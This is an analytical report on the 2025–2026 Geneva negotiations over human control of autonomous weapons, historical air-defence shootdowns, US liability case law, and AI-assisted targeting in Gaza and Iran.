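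Negotiators dropped the word "meaningful". Belgium recalled in 2026 that it and many other countries had originally wanted "meaningful human control", and that "human judgement and control" was already a compromise. The drafts added "context-appropriate", which left open when the human had to act. In May 2025 the chair asked governments whether IHL always requires direct control while a weapon selects and attacks a target, or whether people can sometimes exercise control beforehand (Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*). They were still arguing about this 16 months later.

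The version dated 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contained wording on which the group had provisionally found consensus. It covered weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks, even if a human had set the parameters of the target. It prohibited any use of such a weapon if the user could not anticipate and limit its effects as IHL requires. On the human role, it stated that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure compliance with international law. States "should" ensure this through measures that included the following:

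- operating the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations and giving due regard to ethics
- limiting the types of targets, duration, area and number of attacks that the weapon can make by itself
- preventing the weapon from significantly changing its mission without human intervention
- making sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself
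- keeping the weapon within a defined perimeter and using it only against military objects.

The second measure closely resembles the ICRC's limits. The December version also dealt with one of two gaps that Article 36 (2025) had complained about in February, the lack of a clear requirement for users to understand the weapon. It said that states should use testing and training to ensure that commanders and operators understood what the weapon could and could not do. The other gap concerned weapons that target people, which the text did not ban, although a state that followed the last measure literally would use its weapons only against objects.

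### What changed in the final week

The experts met for the last time under this mandate from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The chair circulated a draft final report in July and another on 3 September. Arguments over the human role took up much of the week, and many of them appear in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic and unofficial transcript.

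One dispute was about word order. The chair proposed replacing "human judgment and control" with "control and human judgment". Israel supported this because it thought the original phrase could suggest that humans must control a weapon continuously while it operates. The United Kingdom argued that control by people is only one of the controls a military uses, and that the essential thing is human judgment in applying the law. Pakistan replied that if "human" applied only to "judgment", a reader might conclude that a machine could control itself. It also wanted judgment first because people decide what the law requires and then use control to carry out that decision. China, which wanted human control at the centre of the paragraph, also preferred the original order. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) recommended attaching "human"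 to both nouns.

The chair tried to meet these concerns by adding that humans would exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined, from the anticipated effects of the attack, that the weapon's use would comply with the law. Norway and Pakistan thought this might allow a commander to make one determination before launch and do nothing more. Israel disliked the addition because it might require a human determination for every use.

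Ireland proposed a stricter version that would require humans to remain able to act on their judgment "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore objected that an air-defence weapon may have only seconds to respond to incoming threats, too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully. Finland added that every weapon has a point after which nobody can call off the attack. Norway answered that the Irish wording did not require constant control. It read the wording to mean that people had to be able to apply a new judgment to the weapon whenever the law required one.

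The draft of 3 September moved towards the governments that wanted flexibility. It added the words "as feasible" to the paragraph on the factors that people should consider. According to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon, Sri Lanka warned that the words could turn a legal duty into an operational preference. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots feared that states would choose which control measures to apply, but thought that the draft preserved the main progress of the talks, including the recognition that human beings exercise control.

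The chair also deleted a paragraph on making, acquiring, stockpiling and transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL. The chair explained in another United Nations transcript that some governments objected to "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but that "should" might have weakened existing duties. Germany, Austria, Brazil and Cuba were among those that regretted the deletion.

The group was still negotiating on the Friday evening, so the chair stopped the clock, a diplomatic practice that lets a meeting run late while officially ending on time. The group adopted the report by consensus early on 5 September, though the official date is 4 September. Human Rights Watch reported that the adopted text kept a description of autonomous weapons, the need for human control and judgment, and restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with the law. It called the report "significantly watered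 down" and named Russia and the United States among the governments responsible.

The table compares the December version with the results of the September talks.

| Subject | December 2025 | September 2026 | Who wanted what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main phrase | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment", with context in a separate paragraph | Israel, the UK and Australia backed the new order; Pakistan, China and Sri Lanka preferred the old one |
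| Law that applies | International law, "in particular IHL" | International law applicable in armed conflict | The United States proposed the new wording; Israel first asked for IHL alone |
| Number of attacks | One of the listed limits | Missing from the chair's proposal early in the week | Denmark welcomed the deletion; the ICRC, Norway and Nigeria asked for the limit back |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Deleted | Israel wanted to remove it; the United Arab Emirates wanted it kept clearly apart from legal duties |
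| Manufacture and transfer | States to refrain if a weapon cannot comply with IHL | Deleted | The chair removed it after the dispute over "shall" |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account at these stages | Deleted | Human Rights Watch blames "certain states", including Russia and the United States |

Human Rights Watch also regretted the loss of references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. None of those words was in the December text, so negotiators must have added them during 2026 and then removed them. The first two resembled Roff and Moyes's demand for predictable and reliable technology.

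The organisation may go too far when it says the final text narrowed the applicable law to IHL alone. The chair later described the applicable law as international law applicable in armed conflict. Norway had pointed out during the debate that this phrase would include human rights law to the extent that it applies in war. Governments disagree about that extent, so the wording leaves open how far human rights law applies.

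### Whether the words add anything

Several governments joined the consensus on the understanding that they were accepting no new obligations. Türkiye explained this position most fully in a UN-recorded statement hours before the adoption. It said that references to control and human judgment created no legal standard beyond existing IHL and did not require constant direct control. It understood "must" in the text to restate duties that each state already had. Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I, and it did not want its agreement to count as evidence that those duties are customary law. It also opposed treating the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty.

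Israel and Australia likewise regard control and judgment as ways of complying with IHL, not as separate legal requirements. Israel argued that the law requires a lawful result and leaves the decision-making process to the state. Russia accepts that human control helps ensure compliance, but wants each state to choose its own forms and methods of control. It sees no convincing case for new restrictions and claims that autonomous weapons can reduce harm in war.

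China called for human control to be a core element, but tried to remove much of the detail that would give the term practical effect. It objected to limits on duration, area and scale, and called the word "responsible" in "responsible chain of command" subjective. It also objected to the clause on changing a mission, because it thought the clause could rule out reliable prior authorisation by humans.

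The United States tried to strengthen some parts of the text and weaken others. It argued that IHL always requires a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and measures to limit harm to civilians in an attack with an autonomous weapon. The chair's draft required only that those responsible "can" limit a weapon's effects, which the American delegate considered too weak because humans actually need to limit them. But the United States wanted duties to intervene during an attack, or to deactivate the weapon, to apply only where feasible. This is close to the Pentagon's approach, in which much of the human judgment can come before launch.

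The ICRC agreed with these governments in part, telling the group that IHL does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. The law requires humans to control the weapon's effects in a particular attack, and the ICRC derives this from existing rules that oblige users to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. However, it considered the measures in the text the minimum needed to do that, not options for states to choose from. Belgium and Ireland saw the value of the exercise in spelling out what control involves for this kind of weapon, and did not want paragraphs that merely restated IHL.

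American negotiators had suggested that people could give effect to their judgments through measures taken before a weapon's use. Pakistan said that if this meant only acting with care and diligence, a careful commander would have met the obligation whatever the weapon could do. A careful commander may still have no means of stopping a weapon, and the delegate distinguished care, "a standard of conduct", from capacity, "an ability to act".

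The wording therefore seems to matter in at least some cases. A state that must ensure its forces can limit a weapon's effects has to buy the radio link, timer or software that makes this possible, whereas a state that owes only careful conduct may decide that good intelligence is enough. Sceptics can reasonably reply that Article 57 of Protocol I already requires attackers to do what is feasible, and that a new phrase may settle no more cases than the old one if governments interpret it in incompatible ways. Ukraine reminded the group that international criminal law already has a comparator, the reasonable military commander. It also suggested that leaving control and judgment undefined could be a deliberate strategy, provided that governments understood what they were choosing.

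Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the March session that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control. It wants binding measures for human control and a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

### A loitering munition over 100 square kilometres

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. Suppose a commander sends one to search a 10-by-10-kilometre area for up to two hours. It will attack the first vehicle that matches its stored profile of an enemy missile launcher, without anyone approving the strike.

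The commander has to judge the risk before launch. Suppose the munition scans 500 civilian trucks during its flight and mistakes one truck in 1,000 for a launcher. If four launchers are also in the area, it recognises all of them, and it is equally likely to meet any matching vehicle first, its chance of hitting a civilian truck is about 9%. If the launchers left before it arrived, the chance rises to about 39%, because there are no launchers for it to hit first. Cutting the search to one hour, and the number of trucks to 250, would reduce that 39% to about 22%. A limit on duration can therefore help, but the commander's information about the launchers matters even more.

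Under the Pentagon's directive, the munition is an autonomous weapon because its target profile describes a class of vehicle. It needs senior review unless an earlier approval or a waiver covers it. Studying the traffic and the intelligence before launch can count as human judgment, and nobody has to watch the munition in flight.

The December text also covers the munition, and treats the two-hour limit and the 100-square-kilometre boundary as examples of control. A human must still be able to anticipate and limit the effects, so 500 trucks and an unreliable tip about the launchers might make the launch unlawful. The September text leads to much the same answer for the basic case, but the answers differ when the facts change.

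| Change in the facts | Pentagon directive | December 2025 text | September 2026 talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commander sends the munition after one column of launchers that she has identified | Semi-autonomous if the military intends to use the weapon only in this way; no senior review | Probably still autonomous, because the weapon can select targets by itself | Unclear, because both the weapon's capability and the commander's choice of group matter |
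| Refugees drive into the area after 70 minutes | No general requirement for a way to stop the weapon, but the law of war still applies | People should be able to deactivate it, "and/or" it should be able to disable itself | Norway wants people able to act on a new judgment; Israel accepts measures taken before launch |
| The launchers leave and the software widens the search | The munition must break off or seek more input if it would exceed the commander's intentions | A human should have to intervene before any significant change | A human must authorise a material change; Türkiye accepts authorisation in advance |
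| The commander launches 12 munitions | The commander's intentions and care set the limit | States should limit the number of autonomous attacks | The chair's proposal covered this only through the general "scale" of the operation |
| The profile matches a common utility truck that the enemy also uses | No specific restriction on this type of target | Use only against "military objects", which may not settle the case | The ICRC failed to find its stricter limit in the chair's proposal and asked for its return |

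In the case of the column of launchers, the chair's explanation of the September text comes close to the directive. He told delegates that a "specific group of targets" means one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. A class of targets, from which the weapon chooses, does not qualify. But he also said that whether a weapon is described as autonomous depends on what it can do, not its intended purpose. The Pentagon goes by intended use, so an army could label the munition semi-autonomous while a diplomat in Geneva called it autonomous because it can search for a class of vehicle.

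The refugees matter more in practice. Because the December text says "and/or", a munition with no radio link might satisfy the deactivation measure by destroying itself after two hours, but that would not protect refugees who arrived after 70 minutes. Norway's approach would protect them better because it links the legal requirement for a new judgment to a practical ability to act on it. The American proposal would require measures to redirect, suspend or cancel the attack "to the extent feasible", and enemy jamming might make them infeasible. In Israel's view, the commander could have dealt with the risk earlier by choosing another time or area. Under all of these approaches, the launch could still be unlawful if the commander should have expected refugees on that road.

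The ICRC wants to limit these weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as missile launchers, which have no civilian use. It gives the example of a utility truck, which civilians also use. A munition's sensors may identify the truck's model correctly, but the munition could still strike a truck that isn't a lawful target.

Neither the directive nor the Geneva texts set a maximum area or duration. The ICRC acknowledged this during the debate, noting that the measures were general and left the details to each case. Reviewers could therefore disagree about the same launch. Two hours over 100 square kilometres of empty desert may be cautious, even though 10 minutes over a market town may be reckless. American forces must follow the directive as an internal order, but neither Geneva text is binding.

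### The Review Conference of November 2026

The experts' report recommended that the CCW's Review Conference, which meets every five years, endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. The UN General Assembly had already asked the members to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". In September 2025, 42 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). By the end of the experts' session a year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 such states. Of these, 70 were CCW members, which is a majority of the membership but not enough to override an objection under the consensus rule.

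The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records the members' disagreement in September, as they prepared for the conference. Austria regretted that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, but still considered the elements a solid basis for a treaty. It warned that "another deliberative mandate will not solve any outstanding issues". Russia wanted the experts to keep discussing the subject within the CCW and opposed new restrictions. China hoped for a mutually acceptable mandate but did not specify one. The ICRC (2026) had asked members to use the conference to launch negotiations on a new protocol.

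The conference ran from 16 to 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol, according to the legal news service Jurist. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, a looser test than the earlier counts used. The United States favoured voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing IHL already governs the technology. Because of these two countries' opposition, the members could not agree to start negotiating a treaty. Amnesty International UK's *Geneva* reported at the time that the previous Review Conference, in 2021, had also ended without agreement on new rules after the same two countries objected.

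This time the members agreed to give the experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument on autonomous weapons. Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the result a "significant step forward" after more than 10 years of talks. The ICRC regretted that the members had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules, and repeated its call for "meaningful human control". Stop Killer Robots objected that the compromise would delay a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

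The mandate requires the experts to draft an instrument, whereas the previous mandate required only elements for one. Governments postponed the choice between a binding protocol and a voluntary framework until the drafting is finished. The experts will then recommend one, and the members will again have to decide by consensus.

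## Missile systems that shot down the wrong aircraft, 1988 and 2003

In Geneva, Singapore cited air defence as a task that leaves people little time to intervene. Crews have supervised automated air defences for decades, and official inquiries have examined some of their worst mistakes. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. People took part in the decision to fire in all three shootdowns.

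### Iran Air 655

Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links a long-range radar to computers, displays and missiles. Aegis could track many aircraft at once but could not identify their types. The crew had to work that out from each aircraft's altitude, speed, route and coded transponder replies.

At 10:13 on the morning of 3 July, Vincennes opened fire on Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. Four minutes later, and 27 minutes late, Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. The Vincennes crew knew that Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there, and there had been intelligence warnings of an attack around the 4 July holiday.

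The timeline below comes from the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team built it from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony. Times are in Iranian local time, and distances are in nautical miles.

| Time | Distance from ship | What the ship's system recorded | What the crew believed or did |
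|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 miles | An aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas with a civilian transponder code | Classed it as unknown and assumed to be an enemy |
| 10:20 | 34 miles | 6,160 feet and climbing; civilian code only | An operator reported a military code associated with Iranian F-14s |
| 10:21 | 28 miles | About 7,000 feet and climbing | Told headquarters the ship would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away; someone called out that it might be an airliner, and the captain raised his hand to acknowledge this |
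| 10:22 | 20 miles | About 10,000 feet and climbing | The captain held his fire and the crew repeated its radio warnings |
| 10:23:45 | 15 miles | About 11,000 feet and climbing | An operator soon began to report that the aircraft was descending |
| 10:24:05 | About 12 miles | About 12,400 feet and climbing | The captain gave the order to fire |

Two missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, eight miles from the ship. Captain Will Rogers had decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first learned of a possible threat.

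The report that Flight 655 was an F-14 probably began with a transponder query set to the wrong distance. The operator had to set the distance at which his equipment listened for replies, and this setting did not follow the aircraft automatically. He left it near the airport for almost 90 seconds while Flight 655 flew on. Investigators concluded that he could have picked up a signal from a military aircraft on the ground, because atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far.

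The false report of a descent is harder to explain. Four large screens in front of the senior officers showed each aircraft's position, course and speed, but could not show its altitude in real time. An officer had to read the altitude from a smaller console. Rogers was watching the gunboats. One of his two main guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots to aim the other had thrown books and loose equipment to the floor. He relied on his air-warfare officer, who relied on an operator who by the end was yelling that the aircraft was coming down. The air-warfare officer did not check the console in front of him, which would have shown the aircraft climbing.

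Navy medical experts suggested that the operator had unconsciously rejected data that did not fit the attack he expected, a process they called "scenario fulfillment". Fogarty also thought the operator might have confused range and altitude. One supervisor remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. Investigators traced this to a reading from 33 seconds after the missile struck, when the airliner was falling into the sea.

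The Pentagon's first public account contained similar mistakes. It described the airliner as diving and outside its normal air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The tapes helped correct that account, which is a good argument for the record-keeping the Senate committee wants for autonomous weapons.

### How the Navy judged the crew

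Fogarty found no negligence. He wrote that Aegis "functioned as designed", and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. He also held Iran partly responsible for letting an airliner fly so close to a battle. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, held Iran mainly responsible.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal" and gave the air-warfare officer a non-punitive letter of censure. Crowe doubted that this one piece of information would have decided whether the ship fired, since the aircraft was still flying towards it and had not answered the warnings. On Crowe's advice, the secretary of defense, Frank Carlucci, had the letter withdrawn.

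The pilot's failure to answer the warnings was weaker evidence of hostile intent than it seemed. Some warnings addressed an "Iranian F-14", and an airline pilot would have no reason to think that meant him. Fogarty concluded that the pilot was probably too busy after take-off to monitor the emergency frequency, and that the Navy's standard warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for.

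Another American warship, USS Sides, was about 18 miles from Vincennes and tracked the same aircraft. Its crew had much the same radar picture, and its captain correctly judged that the aircraft was no threat. Two of his crew recalled identifying it as a regular airline flight. The comparison is imperfect because Sides was not fighting gunboats and the aircraft was not heading straight for it.

US Department of Defense investigators judged Rogers mainly by what his crew had told him, which makes his decision easier to defend. A civil court would probably have considered the crew as a whole, and the air-warfare officer's failure to look at his own console might have been enough to make an ordinary employer liable.

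### The Patriot shootdowns

In 2003 the Patriot batteries were in the Gulf to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. At 2:48 a.m. Kuwaiti time on 23 March, a Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew saw a symbol on its display that meant an anti-radiation missile was coming directly at it. The crew queried the track's transponder, got no answer and fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

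The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British board of inquiry. The Patriot computer classified missiles partly by their flight path. Its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The board thought the criteria should have been based on the known threat from Iraq.

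Several other things had gone wrong. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure, and the crew received no cockpit warning. The battery could not use a second, unencrypted type of query because it had not loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery had to contact headquarters through a neighbouring battery and lacked a full picture of the airspace.

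The army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, but had not focused on false alarms. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The American investigation concluded that the crew had followed its procedures and rules of engagement and was not negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

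Ten days later, on 2 April, two F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier from central Iraq. One battery mistook an F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and reported it to a command centre, which marked the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was aimed at it. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes the official finding that the operators became "increasingly confident" as their reports agreed. The command centre ordered two launches, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The military disciplined nobody. The public summary gave no exact timings and did not explain why the operators took the jet for a missile.

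The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the secretary of defense, reviewed the Patriot's performance across the whole war. The batteries had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of those missiles did any damage. But the encrypted transponder system meant to identify friendly aircraft had "performed very poorly", as it had in many earlier exercises. Air-defence systems also shared too little information with each other. The Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic, which would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile.

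With so many friendly flights, even a very accurate system can produce many false alarms. Suppose the Patriots had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile. There would have been about four false warnings alongside nine for real missiles, so nearly a third of the missile warnings would have been wrong, and a crew that had learned to trust every warning would not have known this. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training.

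### Whether a veto amounted to control

A rule that a human must approve each attack would not have prevented any of the three shootdowns, because all three would have complied with it. Horowitz and Scharre's definition of meaningful human control requires more than approval, including an informed decision.

Rogers could withhold fire, and he did so once, at 20 miles. The ship also had accurate data on board. His decision to fire was deliberate but badly informed, partly because the display left out the most useful number. Crowe recommended that the Navy consider showing on the large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

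The crew that shot down the Tornado had much less control. It had about a minute to act on a symbol and a failed query, with no independent picture of the airspace to check them against. It could have waited, but if the symbol had been right, its members might have been killed. The F/A-18 case involved more people, but they did not check one another's judgment independently because each took the others' agreement as confirmation.

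The Vincennes crew also got the altitude wrong even though the computer's figure was correct, while the operators in Kuwait accepted an incorrect computer output, probably because of automation bias. More human involvement could have saved the Tornado if the operators had also had better information, but the Vincennes officers needed to pay more attention to the computer. A useful standard would therefore have to consider what evidence the operator had besides the machine's conclusion, and whether there was time to examine it.

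Better technology has not ended such mistakes. In December 2024 another American cruiser, USS Gettysburg, fired at two US Navy jets over the Red Sea within about a minute. One missile hit a jet and forced its crew to eject. The Navy's investigators concluded that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

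### Koohi v. United States

Some families of people killed on Flight 655 sued in the United States. Their claim against the government was barred by the combat exception in the Federal Tort Claims Act, which excludes claims "arising out of the combatant activities" of the armed forces in time of war. Other plaintiffs sued companies that helped build Aegis, including General Electric and RCA.

In *Koohi v. U.S.* (1992), the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit rejected both sets of claims. Congress had not declared war on Iran, but the court held that "time of war" also covers significant, organised fighting that the president has chosen to enter. The court did not have to decide whether the crew had been careless, because the exception protects the government even if they were. It added that the result would have been the same if the crew had shot down the airliner deliberately.

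The court gave three reasons Congress might have wanted this. Negligence law is supposed to make people more careful, but too much caution in battle can get people killed. War also injures huge numbers of innocent people, and the court saw little sense in compensating only those injured by mistake. Finally, it doubted that Americans wanted to punish service members for errors made while defending themselves.

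The claim against the manufacturers was harder to decide because the exception does not mention companies. The families alleged that the design of Aegis was defective. The court decided that letting them sue would create a duty of care in combat that Congress had tried to exclude. Under this reasoning, a weapon's maker could be immune even if the defect was entirely its own fault.

### The government-contractor defence

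Companies had another defence, which the Supreme Court had created in *Boyle v. United Technologies* in June 1988, a few days before the Vincennes incident. A Marine helicopter pilot had drowned after crashing during training. His father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outwards, but the government's contract required this.

The US Supreme Court reasoned that the government is immune when it uses its discretion to choose a design, and that suing the company for following the design could defeat that immunity. Companies might also refuse such work or charge more for it if they faced such suits. The Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) restates the three conditions for the defence: the government must have approved precise specifications, the equipment must have conformed to them, and the supplier must have warned the government about the dangers they involved.

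The *Boyle* defence is narrower than the immunity in *Koohi*. If the Navy had approved a detailed specification for large screens that did not show altitude, and knew the risks, the makers of Aegis would have a strong defence. If the Navy had asked only for a clear picture of the battle and a company had chosen to leave out altitude, *Boyle* would probably not protect the company. The defence generally does not cover standard commercial products, which could matter for a military that buys software off the shelf.

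### What Hencely changes

After *Koohi*, other federal appeals courts also gave contractors broad protection in war zones. The Supreme Court rejected the broadest version of this protection on 22 April 2026, in a case that arose from a 2016 suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. The bomber, Ahmad Nayeb, was a Taliban operative who worked on the base for a subcontractor of the American company Fluor. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier, confronted Nayeb before he could reach a larger crowd, and the explosion left Hencely permanently disabled.

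The army's investigators blamed Fluor above all. Its staff were supposed to keep Nayeb in constant view when he was away from his work site, but he went undetected for nearly an hour. They had also let him check out tools he did not need for his job, which he used to build the bomb. Hencely sued for negligence under South Carolina law. A federal appeals court held that federal law blocked the suit because it arose from combat activities under military command, even if Fluor had disobeyed the military's instructions.

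The US Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the exception for combat protects the government's own decisions, and that Hencely was suing over conduct the military had neither ordered nor authorised. The court sent the case back without deciding whether Fluor was liable. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *No Orders, No Preemption* (2026) describes the ruling as replacing a categorical rule with an inquiry into what the contractor did.

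*Hencely* does not help anyone suing the government itself, so families like those of Flight 655 would still lose that claim. The majority also did not discuss *Koohi*, which leaves the position of weapons makers uncertain. The ruling makes it hard to argue that every negligence claim connected with combat is automatically barred, which was close to the Ninth Circuit's reasoning about Aegis. But Fluor was providing services on a base, whereas a missile manufacturer could argue that the harm came from an officer's decision to fire, which is plainly a military decision.

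Suppose a company sells the army software that recognises missile launchers. The contract sets a maximum error rate but leaves the training data to the company, which carelessly includes hundreds of mislabelled pictures of buses. An officer relies on the software and destroys a bus. The passengers' families would probably lose at once under *Koohi*, but after *Hencely* they could argue that the army never approved the bad data. They would still have to prove that the data caused the strike, and the company would blame the officer for not checking.

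### The case for immunity

That last argument is one reason three justices dissented. Fluor had said that it would blame the military for the bombing, and Justice Samuel Alito warned that the company could therefore demand sensitive documents and question commanders under oath. A jury might judge the policy of employing Afghans on the base, which the government had adopted for strategic reasons. In Alito's view, the Constitution gives the federal government sole power over war, so state negligence law does not apply to combat operations.

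Another concern is that taxpayers may pay for at least some of the extra liability. Days after the ruling, Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that defence companies were likely to reconsider their risks and prices. In its opinion, the majority replied that the Defense Department had told contractors as early as 2008 that they could be liable for their own negligence, and that Congress knows how to protect contractors when it wants to.

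These reasons are strongest for the captain who has a minute to decide whether his ship is under attack, and much weaker for an engineer who has months to design a display or test a classification rule. Liability at the design stage would not make anyone hesitate in battle, and it might reveal defects before a war. It could also bring out evidence that the military does not publish. For example, the Defense Science Board released only a summary of its report on Patriot, and the full version is classified.

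Immunity leaves injured people dependent on governments. Hencely could not sue the United States, and White's family faced the same immunity. Foreign victims have to hope that the two states reach a settlement. Iran took the case of Flight 655 to the International Court of Justice, where individual families cannot sue. The United States eventually paid $61.8 million for the passengers, about $213,000 each, without admitting legal liability, according to The Black Vault, a website that collects declassified documents.

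## Target lists generated by software in Gaza and Iran

The crews in 1988 and 2003 had minutes at most to judge a single aircraft. Decision-support software, by contrast, can propose thousands of targets, many of which nobody has to strike immediately. A person still approves each attack, but reports from Gaza and Iran have raised doubts about how meaningful that approval is when software has done most of the preparation.

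### From raw data to an approved strike

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the main American example, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. Maven puts satellite images, drone video, radar data, intercepted communications and documents on one map. In 2024 it drew on 179 data sources at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East.

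Image-recognition models search the pictures for possible targets and draw a yellow box around each one. An analyst is supposed to check the label. A user can then select the object as a target, and the software ranks the aircraft or missiles that could hit it by time, distance and fuel. The user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Analysts can also use a language model to ask questions about the data in ordinary English, look for patterns across thousands of detections and draft courses of action.

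A person therefore steps in at least twice, once to confirm what the object is and once to order the attack. But if both people look at the same screen, the second check may add little to the first.

In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous, but the comparison from the exercises covers staffing and speed, not mistakes. According to 2024 figures in Air Force Times, Maven was right about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in bad conditions, while human analysts were right 84% of the time. The technology has improved quickly since then, so those figures are a poor guide to the version used in 2026.

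Software can also nominate people as targets. It scores each person on how closely their data resemble those of known militants and lists anyone above a threshold. Lowering the threshold adds names to the list and usually increases the share that are mistakes.

### What +972 Magazine reported about Lavender

In April 2024, +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* described a software-generated target list in Gaza. The Israeli magazine and its Hebrew-language sister site, Local Call, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. Fortune (2024) cautioned that the officers' accounts were unverified.

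According to the officers, Lavender scored people from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In the first weeks of the war it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The army checked a random sample of several hundred names, found that about 90% were correct, and then let officers adopt the lists without examining why the software had chosen each person. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, and called the human role a "rubber stamp". According to The Conversation's account of the same report, another system alerted the military when people on the list returned home.

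If the 10% error rate held across the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. This is not an estimate of deaths, because the army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject much of this account in their reply to the Guardian, which published the officers' claims at the same time, and in a longer statement, IDF (2024), which they last updated in October 2026.

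| Question | Officers who spoke to +972 Magazine | The IDF |
|---|---|---|
| What is Lavender? | An AI program that marks suspected militants | A database that cross-references existing intelligence |
| Could its output alone make someone a target? | In practice, yes, early in the war | No |
| Who checked each name? | An officer, for about 20 seconds | An analyst, then an authorised intelligence officer; a commander decided whether to strike |
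| How did the army weigh civilian deaths? | It set allowances of up to 15 or 20 for each junior militant | It assessed each strike individually |

Both accounts could be accurate on most of these points, because the IDF describe what their procedures require and the officers describe what they saw people do. But the IDF also deny using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts who is one, which directly contradicts the officers. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that the IDF do not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale, and asks whether anyone could do a real second check in 20 seconds. Logs showing how long analysts spent on each name and how many names they rejected would help resolve the dispute, but the IDF's statements contain no such figures.

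### What is known about AI in the strikes on Iran

The evidence from Iran is firmer because American officials have confirmed that they used AI. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, acknowledged using advanced AI tools and said that commanders kept the final decision, according to Ground News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in war against Iran*. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) reported that, according to senior officials, Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose weapons. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, which began on 28 February.

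That is one target every 86 seconds, but we can't infer from this rate how long anyone spent on each, because many teams work at once and planners may have prepared some of the targets long before the war.

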